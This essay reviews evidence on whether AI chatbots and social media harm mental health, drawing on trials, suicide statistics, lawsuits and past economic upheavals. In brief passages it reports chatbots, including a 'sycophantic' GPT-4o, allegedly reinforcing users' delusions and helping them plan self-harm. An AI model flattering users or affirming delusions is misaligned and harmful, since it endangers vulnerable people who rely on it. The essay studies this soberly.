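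Of the 28 patients whose chatbots seemed to have contributed, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, a significantly larger share than among the other patients. Chatbots may trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have avoided it or developed it later. Age could also explain the difference, since first episodes mostly occur in young people, who are also keen users of chatbots. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024, but the numbers of users and of psychiatrists watching for such cases were also growing, which could explain the timing.

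In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, concluded that there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. It found that some studies of companion apps linked heavy use to loneliness, while others found that the apps relieved loneliness or had no effect. It also warned that vulnerable people may use AI more and be more easily harmed by it. If so, a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people.

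### Randomised trials

Only an experiment can deal properly with the possibility that unhappy people seek out chatbots. If researchers choose at random who uses a chatbot and how, the groups should be equally unhappy at the start.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, was the largest early trial. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The assignments made no significant difference to outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. People who used the chatbot more ended up worse off, but they chose how much to use it, so this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would be better off without one.

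*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

In a November 2026 experiment described in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), one group gave up AI for 14 days and a control group gave it up for one day. Compared with the control group, the 14-day group became less lonely and spent more time with others. They also seemed more satisfied with their social lives, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

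This is the best evidence so far that AI makes ordinary users slightly worse off. It supports the despair argument better than tragic individual cases do, because the effect could reach hundreds of millions of people. The result still calls for caution, because participants knew they were giving up AI, and anyone who agrees to do that for two weeks probably expects to feel better for it. Some of the extra contact may have been practical, such as asking a colleague rather than a chatbot about a spreadsheet. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts, and a small reduction in loneliness is not equivalent to preventing a case of depression.

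The two trials are compatible. A short daily chat may have very little effect on someone who didn't ask for it, while removing a tool that a person uses all day may free several hours. One of the results may also be a fluke.

### Whether chatbots relieve more distress than they cause

Defenders of chatbots can also cite randomised trials. Most people in distress never see a therapist, and a chatbot costs little and is available at any hour. If chatbots help even slightly, the total relief could be far greater than the harm to a few people.

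The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Users' symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on the list, both at the end of the four weeks and four weeks later. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms among users fell by 51 percent on average. That figure compares users' symptoms before and after treatment, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without Therabot.

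Pooled results are less dramatic. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and found an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations. That would be about 2.7 points on the scale used in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, where one standard deviation was 6.7 points. It is more than twice the gap that survey found between daily users and people who never used AI. The same analysis found practically no benefit for anxiety.

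These results support a rough estimate in the chatbots' favour. If one user in 20 turns to a chatbot in distress and improves by 2.7 points, the average gain across all users is about 0.14 points. If AI also makes the tenth of people who use it daily one point worse, the average loss is 0.1 points. The gain is slightly larger, but the one-in-20 figure is invented. At one in 30, the loss would be slightly larger, so defending chatbots on this basis would require better data than anyone has.

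It also relies on trials that differ from everyday use. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list makes the treatment look more effective, because people on the list get no attention, have no reason to expect improvement, and may put off looking for help elsewhere. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an analysis of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by about 0.41 standard deviations when the control group got little or nothing. The benefit disappeared in the two comparisons with another conversational program. Those comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm, but they do suggest that some of the relief comes from typing out one's troubles to anything that replies.

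The trials are also short, and dependence might take a year to appear. A person who feels better after four weeks of nightly conversations could be recovering or forming a habit. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of Ash, another therapy chatbot, for four weeks. It had no control group, which matters because people tend to download such an app when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later without it.

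Finally, unlike ChatGPT, Therabot was designed for patients, and its makers monitored the trial. Among about a hundred users, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. A lonely man talking to a role-play app has no such supervision. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. But with about 60 people in each group, such a trial can reliably detect only fairly large differences.

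Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "not impressed" by the trials so far. That seems too harsh on Therabot, which helped people for two months. But it is a fair judgment of the claim that general chatbots relieve more distress than they cause, because nobody has tested that directly.

### National suicide rates

If chatbots were driving large numbers of people to suicide, national statistics should show it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 49,500 suicides in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, about 49,300 in 2023 and about 48,800 in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the number fell from about 21,900 to 20,300 in Japan but rose from about 12,900 to 14,900 in South Korea. People in all three countries took up chatbots quickly, so it is hard to see a common effect, though someone who looked only at South Korea might have seen one.

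A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in these totals. Between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, American suicides rose by about 2,200, so a change would have to be about that large to stand out. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, about a quarter of adults used AI at least once a week. If these users had an average suicide rate, they accounted for roughly 12,000 of the 49,000 deaths. To add 2,000 deaths, AI would have had to raise their suicide risk by about 16 percent.

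A 5 percent increase in risk would have meant about 600 extra deaths a year. That is a terrible number, but normal yearly variation would have hidden it, just as it would have hidden 600 lives saved. Smaller effects should become detectable as more people use AI. If half of all adults used it weekly, an 8 percent increase in risk would add about 2,000 deaths.

Worldwide totals are even less sensitive. A billion people are about an eighth of humanity, so at average rates they would account for about 90,000 of the 727,000 suicides in WHO's count. A 10 percent increase among them would add 9,000 deaths, which is less than a tenth of the width of the uncertainty range around Weaver and colleagues' global estimate.

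The national figures therefore make a very large effect on suicide unlikely, at least up to 2024 in the countries with good records. If AI had raised the risk among weekly users by half, the United States would have had about 6,000 extra suicides a year, and the total could have fallen only if something else had prevented at least as many. The figures are poor evidence about smaller effects, and about loneliness and depression.

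### The lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan to hurt themselves or others. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. There are also dozens of private suits, and a court has combined some of those about mental health into a single proceeding in California.

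OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It wants rules that apply to every AI company. OpenAI has also asked people to reserve judgement on the private suits, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the system for warning parents did not work properly.

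These are all allegations that no court has tested yet. Eight states suing on the same day is evidence that their lawyers coordinated and that the public is angry. It doesn't add eight independent observations to the medical evidence, because the states rely on much the same kind of cases as the newspapers do. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That settlement gives the states a financial reason to try the same approach again, though it doesn't make their claims false.

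Even if the states win, the medical question might remain open. They are suing under consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), and such laws mostly concern whether a company misled its customers. A jury could decide that OpenAI exaggerated the safety of ChatGPT without deciding that ChatGPT made anyone ill, and a settlement would decide even less.

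The suits could still lead to better evidence. OpenAI has records of its models' replies to people in distress and can see which of those people came back the following week. Outside researchers have no comparable data. Lawyers for the states can ask a judge to order the company to hand over any internal studies of how its users fared, and the judge can decide how much of that material the public may see.

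## What the dispute over social media has established

Lawyers have already obtained research of this kind from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 Meta asked a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook for a week, and those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then cancelled further work, saying that bad press had "tainted" the answers. The experiment became public only in November 2025, through a lawsuit by US school districts, according to a chapter by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch in *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026).

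People who fear mass emotional harm from AI and people who doubt it both cite social media as a precedent. Recommendation algorithms reached billions of people before anyone knew how they affected mental health. If the algorithms harmed a generation, chatbots might do the same, but if the alarm about them was exaggerated, the alarm about chatbots may be too.

### Haidt and his critics

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in the early 2010s. Haidt and Rausch now split this into two claims. One is that social media is unsafe for teenagers who use it in the ordinary way, which in the United States means nearly five hours a day. The other is that its spread caused much of the rise in mental illness. They believe both but admit that the second is harder to establish and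 that their evidence doesn't prove it.

They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, where a claim only has to be more likely true than false. They argue that if they are wrong, children will merely have waited until 16 to open an account. This seems to understate a little what some children could lose. In a survey they cite, 52 percent of US teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted or supported in tough times, and some of those teenagers may have little support elsewhere.

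Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a *Nature* review of Haidt's book that the same research doesn't show social media making young people depressed. She argued that troubled young people use it more, or use it differently. UC Irvine's *Candice Odgers takes on the teen mental health panic with data* describes a 2026 talk in which she said the story of a lost generation fits the data poorly. She worries that adults who focus only on teenagers' phones will miss what teenagers need from them.

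In a 2019 analysis of more than 350,000 adolescents, psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes (Platformer, *What a big study of teens says about social media*, 2026).

The potato comparison makes the link sound smaller than it is. "Variation explained" is the square of a correlation, so 0.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average. The experiments that alarm the other side show effects of roughly that size.

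Haidt and Rausch object that such analyses mix boys with girls, television with Instagram, and depression with general contentment. One review of 226 studies found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Their objection is fair, although anyone who divides data into enough groups will find a strong link somewhere. It doesn't answer Odgers, because unhappy teenagers spending more time online could produce a correlation of any size. Some studies that follow teenagers over time find that heavy use comes before depression, while others find that each predicts the other.

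The strongest evidence against the historical claim comes from comparing regions. Helliwell and colleagues report that people under 25 have become less happy, both absolutely and compared with older adults, only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In regions with about 90 percent of the world's population, young people use social media just as much, but their happiness has risen or at least held up better than older adults'. Haidt and Rausch can reply that the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The two sets of surveys cover different ages and years, so they can both be right. But social media can't be enough on its own to make a generation unhappy, because it hasn't done so in Latin America.

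Official reviews haven't settled whether social media harms adolescent mental health. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on the question, which reached different conclusions. Fewer than 1 percent of their sources overlapped.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this gradual spread as a natural experiment. It combines the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with about 360,000 responses to a national survey of students' health. It compares the change in students' mental health when Facebook arrived with the change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. Individual students didn't choose when Facebook reached their college, so the comparison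 avoids Odgers's objection that unhappy people seek it out.

Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.15. That is roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They estimate that the share of students with depression rose by about 2 percentage points, from 25 percent. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or belonged to no fraternity or sorority suffered more. The researchers think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with their classmates'.

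The survey shows no sign that mental health was already declining at the colleges that got Facebook early, though it might have declined there anyway. Within the same college, students with longer exposure also had worse mental health. A more serious limit is that Facebook had no news feed in 2005, so the study can't show what recommendation algorithms do, though it does suggest that a social network can harm people without them.

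Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. The calculation assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years, even though the product changed almost completely in that time, so the figure is best treated as an illustration.

Haidt and Rausch cite studies of the arrival of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health afterwards, mostly among the young. They also cite one American study that found the opposite, which the researchers attributed to a stronger local economy. Broadband brings jobs, games and pornography as well as Instagram, so these studies are weaker evidence about the effects of social media than the college study.

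### Paying people to leave

The largest experiments took place before the 2020 US election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They offered a random 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

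Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant by the researchers' own threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, 0.111 standard deviations, which fits Haidt's concern about girls. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and nobody under 18 took part.

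Meta staff worked on the study, although the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over what it reported. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed it. According to phone records, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of theirs that way. The experiments therefore mostly compared one app with another and can't show what happens when someone puts the phone away.

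Smaller trials report larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, the most recent meta-analysis, pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age, who typically cut down on social media for one to three weeks. Depression improved by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. Results varied widely between trials.

The meta-analysis's average benefit of 0.22 is more than five times the 0.039 improvement in depression that Allcott and colleagues found among people who left Facebook. Their experiments had several times as many participants as all 35 pooled trials combined, so they can't be among those trials. The pooled trials averaged about 200 people each, enough to reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger. If researchers publish the small trials that happen to find a large benefit and shelve some of the others,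 the average will be too high. Participants' expectations may also add to the benefit, as in the trial where people gave up AI. But the small trials may have recruited people with more to gain. The true average for adults is probably closer to the large experiments' result than to the meta-analysis's.

How researchers group the trials also matters. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch report that when other researchers divided his data by length of break, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse and longer ones made them feel better. That pattern would make sense if people miss an app for a few days and then get used to living without it.

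### What a small effect means

An effect of 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations is almost nothing for one person. If 100 people were ranked from least to most depressed, it would move someone in the middle past two to four of the others. On the 27-point depression scale in the US survey by Perlis and colleagues, it equals between a third and two thirds of a point, and the smallest change the scale can record is one point. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the average improvement was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

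Across a billion people, the same shift could put millions more above the cutoff for an illness. Suppose their depression scores follow a bell curve and 10 percent are already above the cutoff. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 standard deviations, the share becomes 10.9 percent, or 9 million more people. A rise of 0.1 makes it 11.9 percent, or 19 million more. The Happier Lives Institute made a similar point about an effect of 0.09, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026).

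However, those extra millions were already just below the cutoff, and each of them has become worse by less than a point, so calling them 19 million new cases of depression overstates the harm. The calculation also turns small errors in the effect into large errors in the number of cases. If participants rate themselves 0.05 standard deviations happier only because they expect a break to help, 9 million of the cases never existed. Haidt and Rausch use this kind of calculation, starting from an effect of 0.22, to predict that using less social media could reduce depression among young adults by about a third. With the effect of 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, the same method gives a reduction of about a tenth.

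As with chatbots, the average may hide severe harm to a minority. If 5 percent of users got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average effect would again be 0.05. Among a billion users, that would be 50 million people with a serious problem. Allcott and colleagues checked whether people who were unhappier at the start gained more by leaving and found no significant difference. This is mild evidence against a hidden minority, though vulnerable people might differ in some way other than initial unhappiness.

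### When everyone uses the same product

A teenager who quits an app alone can lose touch with friends who stay. A trial in which individuals quit therefore measures the benefit of leaving minus the harm of losing touch. If her whole school left, she would get the benefit and keep in touch with her friends there.

Trials can also miss harm to people who never joined social media. If teenagers stopped meeting after school because everyone was at home on their phones, that would affect users and non-users alike. Both groups in a trial would experience this change, so comparing them can't reveal it.

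A 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn suggests that many users feel trapped in this way. American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students would leave too, the students were willing, on average, to pay for that to happen. These prices measure what students want and don't show whether the apps make them depressed.

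The college study can capture group effects, because Facebook reached a whole campus at once and about 85 percent of students joined. If those effects were large, the study should have found much more harm than experiments on individuals did. But it found that severe depression rose by 0.07 standard deviations, while an earlier experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook found an effect of 0.09 on a similar question. Braghieri and colleagues warn that the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion. Still, anyone who thinks group effects are many times larger than individual ones has to explain why they didn't appear at the colleges.

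### Australia's first year

A country that removed a whole age group from social media would provide a much better test. Australia has tried to do this since 10 December 2025, when a law began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16. Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts (*One year on from Australia’s social media ban*, The Irish Times, 2026).

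Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents from before the country's social media ban for under-16s until three months after it took effect. At three months, more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Some had fake accounts and others borrowed an account from a friend or relative, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not fall among those aged 12 and 13.

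A second study surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable, since teenagers also drink despite the age limit and few people want to abolish it.

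These results measure social media use and provide almost no evidence about mental health. If Australian teenagers are no happier in 2027, Haidt can point out that they never left social media, and Odgers can point out the same if they are happier. Even with perfect enforcement, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would require about 1,600 people in each, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would require over 6,000 in each. Britain plans to enforce its own limit from spring 2027, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. A stricter system there, with a large survey before and after, could teach researchers more than Australia has so far.

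### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that the decision came a day after a verdict in New Mexico that campaigners also welcomed. The Los Angeles judge let the $6 million verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

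The jury decided what had happened to one person. Its verdict could be right even if social media does no harm on average, just as peanuts can kill someone with an allergy although most people eat them safely. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that social media caused a national rise in depression.

Lawsuits and whistleblowers have been more useful as a source of documents. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience such harms, which also include bullying and blackmail over sexual images. The case that social media is unsafe for children is therefore stronger than the case that it makes the average child depressed. A parent could sensibly keep a 12-year-old off Instagram without accepting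 Haidt's account of the 2010s.

### What carries over to chatbots

Evidence about the emotional effects of AI is likely to arrive late, as it did for social media. Braghieri and colleagues published their results 18 years after Facebook launched, and Allcott and colleagues published theirs more than four years after their experiment. By then the products had changed. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a careful study of a chatbot may describe one that nobody uses any more. The first year of Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s also suggests that governments will find it hard to take a product away from teenagers who already rely on it.

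Small average effects can add up to substantial harm in any product with a billion users, but the size of Facebook's effect doesn't carry over to chatbots. Facebook seems to have harmed students by showing them classmates who looked happier or more popular, which chatbots don't do. A chatbot can do things a feed can't, such as agree with one person's delusion for hours, or recognize that someone is in distress and respond well. Newer models did better in Transluce's tests, which suggests that a company can improve those responses for every user at once. Nobody can work out from the Facebook studies whether the overall effect of chatbots will be larger or smaller than 0.085 standard deviations.

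Social media's record gives only limited support to the idea that AI will cause catastrophic emotional harm. Two more depressed students in every hundred is a serious harm, and the number could be much higher if AI proves several times worse. But after two decades and billions of users, researchers are still arguing over whether social media's average effect is large enough to matter. Anyone who expects chatbots to cause a catastrophe needs a reason to think their effects will be very different from social media's, such as the loss of work and purpose, which social media never threatened on the same scale.

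Australian children don't seem to have moved to chatbots when the social media age limit took effect. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI. Most of them were still on social media, so they had little reason to look for a substitute.

Chatbots should also be easier to leave than social media, because a woman who quits Instagram may lose some of her friends, while quitting a chatbot leaves her friendships intact. Trials in which individuals give up AI may therefore come closer to measuring its full effect than trials of social media do. That would change if her friends came to prefer chatbots to company. She could then give up AI for two weeks and find nobody free to see her, and the trial would show no benefit from quitting.

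## How far suicide has risen in past upheavals, and how far it would have to rise

Several past upheavals took away people's work and their place in society. Factories closed across the United States, the Soviet Union broke up, and Greenland went from hunting and fishing to a modern economy within about a generation. Official suicide counts from these upheavals are the best available guide to how many people might die if AI took away work and purpose on a much larger scale.

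### Deaths of despair in the United States

In 2015 the Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that white Americans aged 45 to 54 were dying at a higher rate than in 1999. Deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease had grown fastest. Together these causes killed 37 more people per 100,000 in 2013 than in 1999, which was about equal to the whole increase in the group's death rate. Case called these "deaths of despair". She and Deaton told the Los Angeles Review of Books that 158,000 Americans died such deaths in 2017, and the same number in 2018.

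Suicide on its own rose more slowly. Case and Deaton (2021), in *The Great Divide*, report that it rose 36 percent among Americans aged 25 to 74 between 1999 and 2019, while the world's rate was falling. Among white Americans without a four-year degree, the rate rose from 17.6 per 100,000 in 1992 to 31.1 in 2019, but it hardly changed among those with a degree. Case and Deaton blame the loss of good jobs among people without degrees, along with declining marriage and churchgoing, expensive health care, and a culture in which people who have lost out are told they deserved to.

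The economist Christopher Ruhm thinks the crisis was caused mostly by the drugs themselves. On his account, companies flooded the country with painkillers, dealers followed with heroin and fentanyl, and people died because the drugs were cheap and deadly. He compared counties and found that economic decline explained little of the rise in deaths.

Case and Deaton (2018), in *Deaths of despair redux*, replied that they had never blamed short-term economic conditions. Their figures show deaths rising through the 2008 recession with no visible effect from it. They blamed a much slower decline in working-class life, which affected people who entered adulthood after 1970. They also pointed out that suicide among white adults rose in every state between 1999 and 2015, which would be hard to explain by drugs alone, and that some deaths recorded as overdoses are suicides.

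The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. A cause that acts over forty years and includes jobs, marriage and religion could fit almost any pattern of deaths, and it does little to help forecast the effects of a sudden loss of work. By 2021 Case and Deaton largely accepted Ruhm's account of the overdoses. They still held that despair had made people more vulnerable to drugs, and noted that American soldiers used drugs heavily in Vietnam but mostly stopped when they got home.

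Events since then support the drug explanation, at least for overdoses. Overdose deaths peaked at nearly 110,000 in 2022 and then fell for more than two years, according to Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026). Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs fell by over a third between 2023 and the end of 2024, and *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* presents evidence that traffickers were running short. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* weighs five explanations and also suggests that changes in supply may have played a part. The suicide rate moved far less, from 14.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 13.7 in 2024, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Suicide deaths in the United States rose in 2025* (2026). It is hard to believe that despair fell by a third in eighteen months. Overdoses seem to depend heavily on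 what dealers are selling, so suicide is the better gauge of despair.

### When the jobs go

Unlike the slow decline that Case and Deaton describe, one shock to American factory towns has a clear starting date. In October 2000, Congress made permanent the low tariffs on Chinese goods, which the United States had been renewing a year at a time. Companies no longer had to worry that a failed vote would suddenly make those goods expensive, so they bought more from China, and American factories cut jobs.

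Some industries had faced much larger threatened tariffs than others, mostly because of rates Congress set in 1930. Counties therefore lost different amounts of protection for reasons unrelated to their recent health. Pierce and Schott (2018), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, compared counties from 1990 to 2013. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure ended up with 2 to 3 more deaths of despair per 100,000 people a year than one at the 25th percentile, compared with an average of 20 across all counties in 2000.

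Nearly all the extra deaths were overdoses, and suicide had little relationship with trade. Pierce and Schott reported higher suicide rates in the exposed counties in an earlier draft, but mentioned only overdoses in the summary of the version they published in 2020. Anyone who cites this research as proof that lost jobs cause suicide is probably relying on the earlier draft.

Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*. Opioid deaths rose in counties where a car assembly plant closed, compared with counties where the plants stayed open. Both studies cover years in which opioids were easy to get, so the same layoffs might have killed fewer people in a country without them.

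Robots are the closest precedent for AI, and their spread has been linked to more suicides. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani, which estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with just over eight more deaths from all causes per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and just under four more per 100,000 women of that age. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists suicide among the causes that rose, along with overdoses, homicide and heart disease.

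Studies of AI at work have so far found much milder effects. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* followed Germans from 2000 to 2020 and found no sizeable harm to mental health in the occupations most exposed to AI. In Finland, *AI and Stress* found that using AI at work raised the share of people reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, from about 17 percent. Workers who used AI were working harder but were no more afraid of losing their jobs than before. *AI and Worker Well-being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026), which also used Finnish data, found no consistent link between heavier use of AI and job satisfaction.

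These results are only partly reassuring, because they mostly describe people who still have jobs, and the German data stop two years before ChatGPT's release. Rabasa-Martín and Martínez-Jarreta (2026) call the evidence fragmented in *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*. In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, some clinicians have proposed a diagnosis for people distressed about being replaced by AI, but nobody knows how many patients would qualify.

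Until AI has put large numbers of people out of work, the best evidence of how they would be affected is older research on unemployment. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews this research and predicts that people who lose a dull job may enjoy their days about as much as before, since they swap work for leisure, but that their mental health and satisfaction with life as a whole are likely to suffer, often for years. A worker laid off in a recession can usually expect to find similar work when it ends, but a worker replaced by AI may find that no similar work exists.

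### Russia in the 1990s

The Soviet government kept its suicide figures secret until the late 1980s, and demographers later rebuilt them from the archives. *Age, period and cohort effects on suicide mortality in Russia, 1956−2005* (Jukkala, Stickley and colleagues, 2017) reports that Russia's suicide rate fell by nearly 40 percent between 1984 and 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began a campaign against alcohol. The rate then rose slowly for five years and jumped by 60 percent between 1991 and 1994, as the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1990s it reached 42 per 100,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Suicide costs Russia equivalent of large city*.

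Much of the alarming 60 percent rise in three years was a return to the earlier rate. A rate that falls by 40 percent and then rises by 60 percent ends at 96 percent of where it began, and Russia's ended somewhat higher because it also rose slowly between the fall and the steep rise. After the Soviet Union collapsed and people lost savings, jobs and beliefs, suicide was only a little more common than it had been in 1984. A defender of the despair argument could answer that life in 1984 was already hopeless for many Russians, which may well be true.

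Researchers disagree about how much of the second swing was due to drink. The state lost control of the alcohol market in the early 1990s, and people could buy cheap and often toxic spirits everywhere. The link between drinking and suicide was strongest among middle-aged men, who drank the most. Some researchers instead emphasise the economic slump, or what Durkheim called anomie, a loss of shared rules about what to aim for. The explanations overlap, because many people drank more when their lives got worse.

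Suicide was also a small part of the death toll, and heart disease, accidents and alcohol killed far more people. At the peak, Russia had roughly 23,000 more suicides a year than it would have had at the 1991 rate. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* cites an estimate of 4 million extra premature deaths in Russia between 1990 and 1995, and 7 million across the former Soviet Union.

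### Greenland

Greenland's recorded suicide rate never exceeded 3.5 per 100,000 between 1901 and 1960, according to *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023). An intensive modernisation programme began in the 1950s, as Greenland ceased to be a Danish colony. The same study puts the suicide rate at 28.7 in the early 1970s, 120.5 at its peak in the late 1980s, and 81.3 between 2015 and 2018. The rate may have reached 140 in 1987, according to *Season of birth is different in Inuit suicide victims*.

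The population is tiny, so the peak amounts to about 54 deaths a year, but that is still too many for chance to explain. Poor records can't explain the rise either, because even if early officials missed two suicides out of three, the rate still rose more than tenfold.

Nobody has settled why it happened. Bjerregaard and Larsen (2015), in *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit*, note that the increase coincided with modernisation, but modernisation changed nearly everything at once. Most of the victims were young. Men aged 20 to 24 had a rate of 387 per 100,000 from 1970 to 2018. Suicide among the young began to rise with people born in the 1950s and more than quadrupled among those born later. People born in the 1970s and 1980s grew up when drinking was at its heaviest. Seidler and colleagues suspect that alcohol and abuse in childhood homes connect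 the upheaval to the deaths. If so, the main victims were the children of the adults whose way of life disappeared, and they died fifteen or twenty years later. Harm from AI could be delayed in the same way, in which case a first decade without a rise in suicide would be little evidence that no rise was coming.

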